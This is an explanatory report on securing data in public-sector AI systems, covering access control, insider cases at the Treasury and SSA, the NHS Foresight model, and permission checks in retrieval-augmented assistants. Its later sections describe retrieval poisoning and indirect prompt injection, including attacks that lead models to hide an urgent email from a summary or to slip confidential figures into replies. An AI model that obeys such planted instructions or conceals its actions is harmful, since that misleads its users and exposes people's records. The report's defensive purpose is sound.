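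In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to test such combinations of defences, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at two at a time. They surveyed 35 published defences, adapted 11 to run in one pipeline and explored about 700 combinations. The defences affected each other differently depending on the stage at which each was applied and, within a stage, on their order. If the agency filters its claims and then trains privately, it should test the finished model for both backdoors and membership leakage, because a good result for either defence alone may not hold when the two are combined.

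## Who should have access to the data, and how is that enforced?

Even a privately trained fraud model starts from real claims, which people have to collect, label and store. The agency can limit the harm any one of those people could do by controlling what each person and program can open or change.

The usual starting point is role-based access control, which attaches permissions to jobs. A new caseworker gets the caseworker's permissions on the first day and should lose them when moving to another job. Roles are easy to manage but coarse. If the role lets caseworkers open claims, any caseworker can open a neighbour's claim.

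Attribute-based access control narrows the access a role grants by checking facts about the user, the record and the situation at every request. The agency's software might open a claim only if the user is a caseworker, the claim is on that user's list, the user has declared no connection to the claimant, and the request comes from an agency computer. If an agency has 3 million claimants and 2,000 caseworkers with 150 open claims each, the role alone allows 6 billion pairings of caseworker and claimant record, while the extra conditions allow at most 300,000. These conditions depend on accurate lists, so a caseworker who can reassign claims can still open any claim by adding it to their own list.

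Least privilege means giving each person, program or model only the access its task needs. Programs log in through service accounts, which often have far more access than any employee, to keep nightly jobs from failing. NIST's draft controls for predictive AI suggest giving each training pipeline, working model and monitoring program its own identity, and restricting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computers. The draft also provides for permissions to change over a model's life. The agency's training program, for example, needs to read claims only for a few days each quarter.

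Separation of duties divides a risky task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the person who labels claims does not approve them for training. Zero trust means that being inside the agency's network does not by itself give a user or program access. The software checks identity, device and permission at each request, so an intruder who takes over a computer in one office does not automatically reach the claims database.

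The table below shows how these rules might apply to the benefits agency if it runs the staff assistant on its own computers. "Release" means putting a model into use or sending it outside the agency.

| Who | Read | Label | Change | Approve | Train on | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Own claims | Own claims | No | No | No | No |
| Quality reviewer | Random sample of decided claims | The same sample, without seeing the first label | No | No | No | No |
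| Data manager | Batches awaiting approval | No | Corrections, with a second signature | Batches for training | No | No |
| Database administrator | Encrypted records only | No | Database settings | No | No | No |
| Analyst | Masked claims | No | Training code, after a colleague's review | No | Only by starting an approved run | No |
| Training program (service account) | Approved batches, during a run | No | No | No | Approved batches | No |
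| Scoring program (service account) | The claim it is scoring | No | No | No | No | No |
| Release officer | Test results | No | No | New versions of a model | No | Approved models |
| Labelling contractor | Masked letters it receives | Those letters | No | No | No | No |
| Assistant's supplier | None of the agency's files | No | No | No | No | No |

Roles prevent employees in other jobs, such as the press office, from copying or relabelling claims. The attribute rule stops caseworkers from browsing or relabelling one another's claims, but it doesn't stop them from putting false labels on their own, so separation of duties is also needed. If reviewers made a second decision on 10% of the claims labelled honest, instead of 5%, the chance of catching at least one of 25 false labels would rise from 72% to 93% (1 − 0.9²⁵). The software should also choose the reviewer at random, so that the caseworker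 cannot pass the work to a friend.

Least privilege also makes leakage harder. The analyst never holds the parameter file, so cannot take a copy and attack it with LiRA. Someone who hijacks the scoring program sees only one claim at a time. Someone who hijacks the contractor's systems finds masked letters, although the masking software will miss some details.

These rules leave several routes of attack open. A gang can still file irregular but honest claims, which caseworkers will label correctly. The supplier's model may already have a backdoor when it arrives. Anyone allowed to query a model can try to extract text from it, and the assistant needs further rules about which documents it can look up for each user. The rules also depend on administrators granting access as approved and withdrawing it on time.

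### Insider access at the Treasury and Social Security

Two American documents from 2026 describe failures of this kind. Both involved insiders and the sort of records that a public body might use for training, although neither involved an AI system. The insiders worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in January 2025 to modernise federal technology. He ordered agency heads to give DOGE full access to their unclassified records and systems.

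GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) examines the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the part of the Treasury through which most federal bodies make their payments. The bureau approved one DOGE employee to read data in three payment systems. An administrator mistakenly let the employee create, change and delete data in one of them, because repeated amendments had made the access request confusing. The bureau corrected the error within a day, and GAO found no evidence that the employee had changed anything. But the bureau had no process for checking that the access it granted matched the access it had approved. The same mistake at the benefits agency would let someone approved only to read labels change them.

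The employee also had not signed the bureau's security rules, though officials had assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had. In January 2025 the employee emailed two people at another agency, without approval, an unencrypted spreadsheet with the names of more than 350 people and the payments made to them. The bureau had set its leak-prevention software mainly to watch for messages going outside the federal government, so the software missed this one. Officials found the email when they examined the laptop after the employee left.

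A second DOGE employee had no account on the payment systems but could ask staff to open any of them and show the data on screen. The logs did not link these viewings to the employee, so the bureau could not give GAO a complete list of the systems involved. GAO's findings about who had access to what are still preliminary. An access table like the benefits agency's would not have helped, since it covers accounts and this employee had none.

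GAO judged that the bureau had fully implemented 5 of the 14 controls it examined. The bureau considered the emailed spreadsheet low risk because it contained no Social Security numbers, addresses or dates of birth. It accepted three of GAO's six recommendations: training before access, a check that access matches the approval, and tighter control of email. It did not say whether it agreed with the other three. It argued that its exit procedures did not apply because the employee worked for the Treasury, not the bureau. GAO replied that the bureau's security procedures make no such distinction.

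The Treasury inspector general's audit of the same bureau, *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), also found weaknesses but reached a milder overall verdict. The *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026) cites that audit as corroborating GAO.

The second document is a notice that the Justice Department filed on 16 January 2026 to correct what the Social Security Administration (SSA) had told a court ten months earlier. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the unions suing SSA in *AFSCME v. SSA*, forwarded it to the appeals court. From 7 to 17 March 2025, members of SSA's DOGE team shared data through links to a server run by Cloudflare, an internet company. SSA had not approved the server for its data and did not learn of the sharing until a review many months later. It has been unable to find out what the team shared or whether the data are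 still on the server.

SSA had assured the court that it monitored its network continuously and that nobody had integrated private servers with its systems. SSA still says in the notice that this was accurate, presumably because the team used the outside server without connecting it to SSA's own. If so, the assurance was true, but the measures it described gave little protection against staff who could send data out.

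SSA also failed to fully enforce the court's order of 20 March 2025, which temporarily barred the team from SSA's personal records. One member was still searching a database of Social Security number holders on the morning of 24 March, a few hours before SSA cut off the team's access. SSA then gave team members two new permissions despite the order. Nobody used the first. The second, for a call-centre system, lasted from 9 April to 11 June, and SSA does not know whether the member used it to view personal data.

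The notice also describes an agreement that a team member signed with a political group seeking evidence of voter fraud, without following SSA's data-exchange procedures. SSA has seen no evidence that the group received any of its records. It made two referrals to the office that investigates political activity by federal employees, and was still reviewing the matter when the notice was filed. SSA did not respond to a request for comment, according to a news report reproduced in Office of Rep. Larson's *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (2026). The Supreme Court had by then restored DOGE's access.

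### Secure data environments

At both agencies, insiders could send records out of the systems meant to hold them. A secure data environment, which British health bodies also call a trusted research environment, is designed to prevent that. Researchers log in to a controlled computing platform, analyse the records there, and take away only results that someone has checked.

A researcher first applies for approval, personally and for a specific project. The operator then opens a workspace containing the data that project needs, usually without names and addresses, and blocks downloads and most internet connections. When the researcher wants to take out a table or chart, a member of staff checks whether it could identify anyone. The checker may refuse a count of three people, for instance, or two tables whose difference would reveal one person.

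AI research already takes place this way. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used the records of 2,125,549 adults in the Cheshire and Merseyside area of England's National Health Service (NHS). The researchers had access for five months, after an assessment of the risks to patients' data. They received diagnoses, medicines and other events as codes, without the free-text notes in which doctors might mention names.

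Such an environment would have blocked the Treasury spreadsheet and the Cloudflare links if its operator had enforced the rules in software. Operators do not always do so. The campaign group medConfidential, which works to protect the confidentiality of medical records, writes in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the research platform of UK Biobank, which holds volunteers' health data, had a function for downloading all the data. Even a well-built environment cannot stop an approved researcher from looking up an acquaintance and remembering what the record contained.

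### Can a trained model leave?

Staff can check a table of 200 numbers by reading it, but they cannot check a model with a billion parameters this way, and some of those parameters may store parts of patients' records. If the operator treats a model like any other result, a researcher could take records out inside it, by accident or on purpose.

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that models should stay inside and only findings should leave, such as which patients benefit from a drug. Researchers would test the model in the environment and then explain what they had learned from it. This works well when the aim is a general medical finding. It works badly when the value of the model lies in its predictions for individual patients, because no short list of findings can replace those. A hospital could instead send a patient's details into the environment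 and receive a prediction. The parameter file would then stay put, but anyone allowed to send queries could still try membership inference or extraction.

An operator that considers releasing a model can test it more thoroughly than an outsider, because the operator has the training records and can withhold a random group of patients before training. It can run membership inference on both groups and report the results separately for patients with unusual histories. It can also check whether the model completes the training records more often than the withheld ones, and whether the model reproduces invented patient records that the operator added to the training data. NIST's draft adds that leakage tests can look for places where an attacker could plant data to make extraction easier.

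Passing such tests would be reassuring but far from conclusive. If the operator tests 3,000 randomly chosen patients and finds no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1% (at 95% confidence), which would be 57,000 patients in a model trained on 57 million people. To show that the attack affects no more than about 100 of them, the operator would have to test some 1.7 million records without finding a leak. The result would also cover only the attacks the operator had tried, whereas differential privacy limits untried ones too. Who receives the model also matters, because an operator can require a hospital to delete its copy but cannot recall a published model.

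### The Foresight case

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, inside NHS England's secure data environment. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data were de-identified records of about 57 million people, covering over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types between November 2018 and December 2023. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks provided computing power but had no access to the data or the model. The trained model had to stay in the environment.

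The researchers announced the Foresight pilot in May 2025 in NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025). They hoped to identify groups at high risk of events such as heart attacks, and to cover minorities and rare diseases that smaller datasets miss. They said Foresight was restricted to COVID-related research for the time being. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), had approved the project with the involvement of members of the public.

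Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had been unaware that data from general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors), collected for COVID-19 research, was training an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection. Kamila Hawthorne, the College's chair, said doctors wanted to be sure data "isn't being used beyond its scope", according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. Their objection has legal weight because each practice is the data controller for its patients' records, as Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*. The practice decides what to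 share and is accountable for the decision.

NHS England agreed in early June to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. It defended the safeguards, saying that only approved researchers could work on the data, that nobody could reach the environment from outside, and that NHS staff checked every result before it left. It also said that a group representing GPs had reviewed its data-sharing agreement with the researchers' consortium.

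medConfidential's complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), disputes that this amounted to approval. NHS England's minutes record that the GPs' group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, however, and medConfidential found no mention of it in the published minutes. Both accounts could be accurate if the group reviewed a general agreement for COVID research and never saw the AI project that later came under it.

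The complaint also describes how HDR UK's board had been approving individual projects itself. NHS England ended that arrangement in June 2025 and sent the pending projects to its own advisers, who, according to medConfidential, did not support most of them. Foresight was not one of these projects, so the advisers' response is weak evidence of its merits, but it suggests that the two approval processes had different standards.

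The two sides also disagree about what "de-identified" means for the patients. NHS England replaced direct identifiers such as names and NHS numbers with a code that still links all of one person's events, so the dates on which a mother of three gave birth could single her out and reveal the rest of her history. The complaint cites ICO guidance that such data are still personal data, and states that the project had not assessed how to prove that the model contained none. The hospital-record model that Tonekaboni and colleagues tested worked in much the same way as Foresight, so their method of giving a model part of a patient's history and checking what it adds would be an obvious starting point for that assessment.

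The dispute is about whether anyone had authorised this use of the records, and nobody has reported a leak. medConfidential accepted that the model remained under NHS England's control and that researchers could have carried out the project safely under the agreed process. NIST's draft lists data tagging as a possible control, and a tag could have marked the GP records "COVID-19 research only", but someone would still have had to decide whether a model that predicts heart attacks after the pandemic counts as COVID-19 research.

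NHS England's page on Foresight, last edited in July 2025, describes the project as paused. After the researchers published a preprint about it in August 2026, medConfidential wrote that they had not submitted the project for approval, and that no results had left the environment because the team had not asked for any to be checked before the pause. According to medConfidential, a 2026 government direction allowed wider use of the pandemic GP data. This could remove one obstacle to restarting the work. The outcome of NHS England's review does not appear to be public. The ICO withheld part of the information when it received a request for its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

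## How is data protected once an AI system is answering questions?

A database can control which users see each row. When a caseworker asks for a claim, the database software checks that the caseworker has permission to see that row before returning it. A trained model can't restrict access this way, because training mixes the influence of all the documents into one set of parameters, which the model uses to answer everybody. If the benefits agency fine-tuned its staff assistant on personnel files, no setting would make them available only to the personnel office.

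Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, argue in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) that fine-tuning a model on files from several departments removes the barriers between those departments. They point out that a model can leak information without reproducing any text. A model fine-tuned on a confidential pay policy might paraphrase it for a clerk who only wanted help with an email. A filter that looks for names and bank details would miss the paraphrase because it can't tell which document a sentence came from. Differential privacy is also a poor fit, since it usually protects one record at a time and a policy may appear in hundreds.

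### Choosing what the model learns

Bhatt and colleagues propose letting a person use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its fine-tuning data.

Suppose the agency has 5,000 employees, of whom 200 are fraud investigators. All of them can read 10,000 guidance documents, and only the investigators can read another 4,000. Under the rule, the agency could train one model on the 10,000 documents for everyone, or a separate model on all 14,000 for the investigators. When the administrator has no preference, the team suggests picking the option that connects the most people to the most documents:

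everyone: 5,000 × 10,000 = 50 million pairs

investigators: 200 × 14,000 = 2.8 million pairs

This count strongly favours the shared model, even though a specialised one may be more useful to the investigators. An administrator can also name the group first and have the software select every document that everyone in the group can read. Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its product for fine-tuning models on a customer's files.

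Neither option suits case files. Each claim is open to one caseworker and a few others, so hardly anyone could use a model trained on all of them. Separate models for 2,000 caseworkers would need retraining whenever a claim moved to another caseworker. The agency would do better to leave case files out of training and let the assistant look them up under each employee's permissions. If a caseworker loses access to a claim, the assistant can stop using it for that caseworker from the next question.

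The rule is sometimes stricter than the risk requires, since models often retain little of a document. But the agency can't know in advance which documents will leak, so a looser rule would require it to guess.

Some researchers are trying to make the model itself respect permissions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces clearly different internal representations under different permission levels. Their method pushes the representations towards the user's permission level. *Permit* (2026) reports a related method, tested on medical data with four permission levels, that greatly reduced leaks and added at most 0.14 seconds to an answer. These methods make leaks rarer but don't rule them out, and someone who steals the model file still has any restricted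 material in its parameters.

### Labelling the answers

The NSA and its partners advise that an AI system's output should generally carry the same classification as its input data. A summary of a confidential letter is then also confidential, so nobody has to judge how much confidential information it contains.

Microsoft has applied a similar rule to files created by its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Since July 2026, these files have inherited the highest sensitivity label in the data used, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026). Kusenberg, an IT consultant, asked Copilot to turn an invented "Highly Confidential" conversation into a report, and the report received that label.

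Such a rule can set the label too high. If the assistant takes an office's opening hours from a confidential letter, the answer becomes confidential, and staff who see this often may stop taking labels seriously. The rule can also set the label too low, because facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive together. An investigator's diary and a list of addresses might together show which claimants are under investigation. For a fine-tuned model, "input data" ought to include the training data, but then one secret document would make every answer secret.

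### Where the permission check belongs

The agency's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, which works in six steps:

1. In advance, a program splits the agency's files into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The program stores each vector with a pointer to its passage and a list of who may read it.
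3. An employee logs in and asks a question, which the embedding model also turns into a vector.
4. The search program finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, perhaps the best five.
5. The software sends those passages to the language model together with the question.
6. The model writes an answer, and the software logs the exchange.

The permission check belongs in step 4, inside the search. The database then compares the question only with passages the employee may read, so forbidden passages never leave the database. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists the usual ways to do this: permission tags on each passage, a separate index for each group of users, or a gateway in front of the database.

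Many systems instead search everything and have the application then discard passages the user isn't allowed to see. This works only if the programmers include the filter in every part of the application. It can also make the answer worse, because if four of the best five passages are forbidden, the model has only one to use.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared the two designs in a simulation of 1,000 queries that included realistic bugs in the application's filter. Filtering after the search leaked forbidden material in two queries (0.2%), while filtering rows inside the database leaked in none. At that rate, 5,000 employees each asking ten questions a day would see 100 leaks a day. But the experiment is small, and the rate depends on which bugs the researchers chose to simulate. The better argument for filtering inside the database is that a mistake elsewhere in the application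 can't undo it. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a wider set of defences, but warns that some leakage remains when the permission data are imperfect or when software has to infer permissions from the text.

A check after step 5 would be unreliable because the model can mix a forbidden passage with permitted ones and reword both, and it may not follow an instruction to keep information secret. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore describes a second checkpoint just before the passages reach the model, which checks permissions again and can remove individual details. The agency could use this checkpoint to give the model a claimant's letter without the paragraph about their health.

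People other than the user may also read what the assistant writes. Bhatt and colleagues would check the permissions of everyone involved, so when a clerk asks for a draft reply to a claimant, the assistant would use only passages that both of them are allowed to see. If the clerk reviews the draft, the software could ask the clerk before adding any other passages. If the assistant sends replies by itself, it should leave those passages out. Claimants have no accounts on the agency's system, so the agency would first have to decide what they are allowed to see, such as published guidance and their own letters.

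### When the permissions are wrong

Even a permission check that works perfectly can expose data if the permission lists are too broad. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view, but that is often far more than anyone intended, according to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026). Typical causes are sites shared with the whole organisation, public links, and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed for years. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) describes customers' permissions when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023 as "an unmanaged jungle".

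Before assistants, the effort of searching protected many of these files. An employee would have had to open hundreds of folders to find the redundancy plan. An assistant finds it in seconds, perhaps in answer to an innocent question. Michael Bargury told John that his company, Zenity, had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for controlling AI agents, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

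Permissions also go out of date. If the assistant's index copies the permission lists once a night, a caseworker who changes teams in the morning can still reach the old team's files through the assistant for the rest of the day, even after losing direct access to them. Checking the live list for each question avoids this but makes searches slower.

Sensitivity labels can add a second barrier, since an organisation can tell Copilot to ignore anything with a certain label. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a failure of this barrier that customers reported on 21 January 2026. On 3 February Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot Chat use confidential emails in people's Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was rolling out a week later.

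Microsoft maintained that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, DIGIT reports. The notice also appeared on a support site for National Health Service staff in England. The NHS told the BBC that any emails Copilot processed stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information was exposed, according to TahawulTech. The harm was probably small, because the ordinary permission check still worked when the label check failed. An agency that relied on labels to make up for careless permissions would have had less protection. Labels also had gaps by design. CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes Microsoft documentation, according to which Copilot could ignore a labelled file in the Office apps but still have access to it in Teams and Copilot Chat.

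### What the vectors reveal

A vector that captures a passage's meaning well enough for searching also carries much of its content. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that attackers can reconstruct the approximate text from a vector, and can sometimes tell whether a given document is in the index. An administrator might protect the index less carefully than the letters because vectors look like meaningless numbers. Restricting access to the letters does not prevent these attacks, so the index needs its own permissions and its own isolated part of the network. The agency should separately secure the file that links each vector to its document.

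One proposed protection is to rotate the vectors, using a different secret rotation for each group of users, so that one group's questions don't match another group's documents. Rotation preserves the similarities within a group, which search depends on. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24, found by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. A quarter turn changes them to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), and their similarity is still 24. An intruder who copies the rotated index can therefore still see which documents resemble each other, and one known letter could reveal the subject of documents similar to it.

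### Documents that mislead the assistant

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants a document, such as a false memo, for the assistant to retrieve and treat as accurate. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the document can mislead everyone who asks a related question until somebody removes it.

A planted passage must rank highly in the search and lead the model to the wrong answer. In PoisonedRAG, the best-known version of the attack, five planted passages per question were enough for a success rate above 90%, according to *TRIS* (2026). The tests used large collections of Wikipedia passages. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) gives the size of one as 2,681,468 passages, of which five are about 0.0002%. The size of the collection offers little protection because the model receives only the few passages that the search returns. If the search returns five passages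 and the attacker's five fit the question best, the model receives only those.

PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker can add documents and knows which question to target. At the agency, claimants can add letters but not guidance. The assistant could therefore use only approved guidance to answer questions about the rules, and use a claimant's letters only for questions about that claim.

Software defences against poisoned passages need careful testing. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. Some defences stopped attacks but also produced the attacker's answer on questions where it had not appeared without the defence. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 questions, and a defence stops 25 of those attacks but causes 10 new successes. The success rate falls from 40% to 25%, but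 that figure does not show that the defence caused 10 false answers.

#### Hidden instructions

A planted document can also contain instructions for the model. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never types anything into the assistant. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to summarise a letter that contains instructions to look up something else or leave out an important fact.

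The security company Gray Swan ran a public test with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the model took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the model mark an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

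Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers have to guess these details, but they can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). An agency that accepts letters from millions of people can't easily limit the number of attempts.

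AI companies have since released stronger models, but these may not solve the problem. In *INFUSE* (2026), an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when automatic checks were used. By the language model's judgement, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Success also depends on how the attack reaches the model. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions planted in emails worked between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model, while instructions in a group chat worked on every model. *LivePI* attributes the group chat result at least partly to how the agent software handled chat messages, which an agency could change without changing its model.

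Researchers have found such weaknesses in products that public bodies use. John mentions a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, made public in June 2025, that allowed what its discoverers called the first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, one that doesn't require the victim to click on anything. Okemwa (2026) reports in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* that a year later researchers found another Copilot flaw, which exposed company files and authentication codes.

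#### Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Some filters screen documents for hidden instructions and others screen answers for secrets, but both kinds miss some. Bhatt and colleagues show that an attacker can have the model disguise a confidential figure as an ordinary detail in a polite reply, so that even the employee who approves the reply won't notice it.

A sturdier approach assumes that some planted instructions will get through. One such system, CaMeL, works out the steps of a task from the user's request and fixes them before the model reads any outside text, so a planted instruction can't add a step. Bhatt and colleagues object that this doesn't stop their attack, because the steps permitted for finding relevant material and drafting a reply already include everything required for the leak. Their own check on recipients stops it, because the model never receives a passage that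 the recipient may not see. However, the check protects only secrets, and the model could still wrongly tell a clerk that a claimant had sent proof of rent.

The agency can limit the remaining damage by restricting the assistant's permissions. While a clerk works on a claim, the assistant could open only that claimant's file. It could draft letters but could not send them, change records or contact outside websites. A hidden instruction in a claimant's letter could then reach only that claimant's file. For anything that affects a payment, the clerk would check the original document instead of the summary.

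### What staff type into chatbots

Employees can also bypass all these controls by pasting records into another company's chatbot. The most prominent reported case involves the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal civilian networks and was one of the NSA's partners on the 2025 guidance on AI data.

In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were marked "for official use only" but were not classified. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) summarises the account, which came from four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The department blocked ChatGPT for most employees, but Gottumukkala had asked for an exception. Security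 software raised several alerts in the first week of August 2025, and senior officials reviewed whether the uploads had done harm. The outcome of that review is not public.

CISA replied that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". It also disputed the timing, saying he last used the tool in mid-July, which doesn't fit with alerts in August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1360* (2026) notes that nobody has published the exact dates. Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February to request the documents and the review, and to ask whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

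In this case the alerts apparently worked, but only after the documents had been uploaded. An exception to a block should therefore have its own limits, such as software that prevents uploads of files with an official marking.

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at an Australian state agency uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT, according to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The spreadsheet held information about 2,031 people in a scheme for homes at risk of flooding, including names, addresses, dates of birth and some health details. The authority has found no evidence that anyone else obtained the data. Its first statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, described the worker as a former contractor and came more than six months after the upload, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded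 Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*.

The authority has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its main systems. The limit on downloads may be more useful, because it also reduces the data that could leak through email, memory sticks and chatbots the authority has not blocked.

Some public bodies have banned AI tools. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese model DeepSeek in October 2026, partly because it sends data to servers in China, according to *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026). The European Parliament reportedly blocked AI features built into staff devices because of similar worries that confidential correspondence would reach the cloud (CX Today). Bans work better when staff have an approved tool for the same task.

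### Who keeps the questions and answers

Public and government-hosted chatbots may look alike to employees but handle their text differently. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI receives whatever people upload to the public version of ChatGPT and may use it to improve the service. The Department of Homeland Security configured its own chatbot, DHSChat, to keep employees' inputs inside federal networks. Many public bodies use an arrangement in between. For example, the British consultation tool Consult runs on outside companies' technology, with an assurance that those companies cannot train on the data.

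A supplier that promises not to train on prompts may still store them. The agency should ask where the text goes, when the supplier deletes it, whether its staff can read it in the meantime, and whether the answers also apply to uploaded files and backups.

An agency that hosts the assistant itself has to answer these questions on its own. If each of the 50,000 daily questions brings up five passages and the software logs them in full, the log gains 250,000 copied passages a day. Anyone who can read the whole log can see material from files they could not open, along with what colleagues asked about whom. Under the NSA's rule on outputs, each log entry should carry the highest classification of the passages in it. The agency could store pointers to the passages instead of copies, so that a reader of the log would still need permission to open each one. The log also needs a deletion date,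 but investigators may want old entries after an attack.

An agency may also be tempted to fine-tune its assistant on the logs, since they contain thousands of real questions with answers. Doing so would put case files into the model's parameters after the agency had kept them out, and every employee could then query the fine-tuned model.

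## What can monitoring detect, and what can be done after an attack?

Access rules and checks before deployment will sometimes fail, so the benefits agency also has to watch its systems in use. NIST's draft controls propose tools that track all activity around the training data and the working model, and that rank alerts by severity. The agency could watch six things:

| What to watch | Possible warning sign | Attack it could reveal | What it could miss |
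|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | An analyst opens thousands of claims in a night | Theft of records | A caseworker misusing a claim on their own list |
| Changes to datasets | One person changes many old labels | Poisoning of stored data | False labels set during normal casework |
| Training runs | A run nobody scheduled, or data with the wrong hash | Swapped data or altered code | Poison in an approved batch |
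| Queries | The same question many times with small changes | Extraction or model inversion | A single well-chosen query |
| Outputs | Another claimant's reference number in an answer | Extraction or faulty permissions | A paraphrased secret |
| Data leaving the network | A large upload to an unknown server | Theft of records or of the parameter file | A photograph of a screen |

Records should also cover changes to settings, because NIST warns that even a minor change could significantly alter what a predictive model does. Some alerts come too late to prevent harm, as with the CISA director's uploads to ChatGPT.

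### Tracing a bad decision to a record

Suppose an auditor finds that the fraud model gave a low score to an obviously fraudulent claim. To check whether poisoned data caused it, an investigator needs four linked records:

1. The decision log holds the exact entries the model received, the score, the threshold, and a hash of the parameter file in use.
2. The training log links that parameter file to a dataset's hash, the training code, the settings, the random seed, and the people who started and approved the run.
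3. A manifest lists every record in that dataset, with its version.
4. The provenance log names whoever entered, labelled or changed each record, with dates.

If the decision log identifies the model only as "fraud model" and the agency has retrained it three times since, the investigator cannot tell which version to examine.

Even a complete trail leads back to perhaps 100,000 training records, each of which influenced the model a little. Retraining can narrow them down. Suppose one of 2,000 caseworkers set the false labels. The investigator retrains the model without the claims that half of the caseworkers labelled. If the new model flags the fraudulent claim, the culprit is probably in the half that was left out. If it doesn't, the culprit is probably in the other half. Halving the suspects each time narrows them to one person in about 11 retrainings, since 2¹¹ = 2,048. This works less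 well if several caseworkers took part, because removing only some of their labels may not change the result.

A problem with the staff assistant is easier to investigate when the cause is a planted document. If the log identifies the five passages the model received, and the version of each, the investigator has to read only those five. The log also needs to record the employee's permissions at the time and the supplier's version number for the model, because the supplier may update the model without the agency's involvement.

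### The risk in the logs

A log good enough for this work is dangerous if it leaks. The manifest is a complete list of the people whose claims the agency investigated, which is what an attacker using membership inference is trying to learn. The decision log duplicates much of the claims database.

The agency can replace claim numbers in the logs with keyed hashes, which are codes computed from the claim number and a secret key stored elsewhere. If the agency used an ordinary hash, a thief could hash all 100 million possible eight-digit claim numbers within minutes and look up each match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the thief doesn't get the key. The people who run the fraud model should not be able to edit its logs, and the software should record who reads them.

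Deciding how long to keep logs is harder. The Social Security Administration learned only many months later that its staff had shared data without approval, and a poisoned record can affect decisions for years. An agency could keep manifests and hashes for as long as it uses the data, and delete the full inputs sooner.

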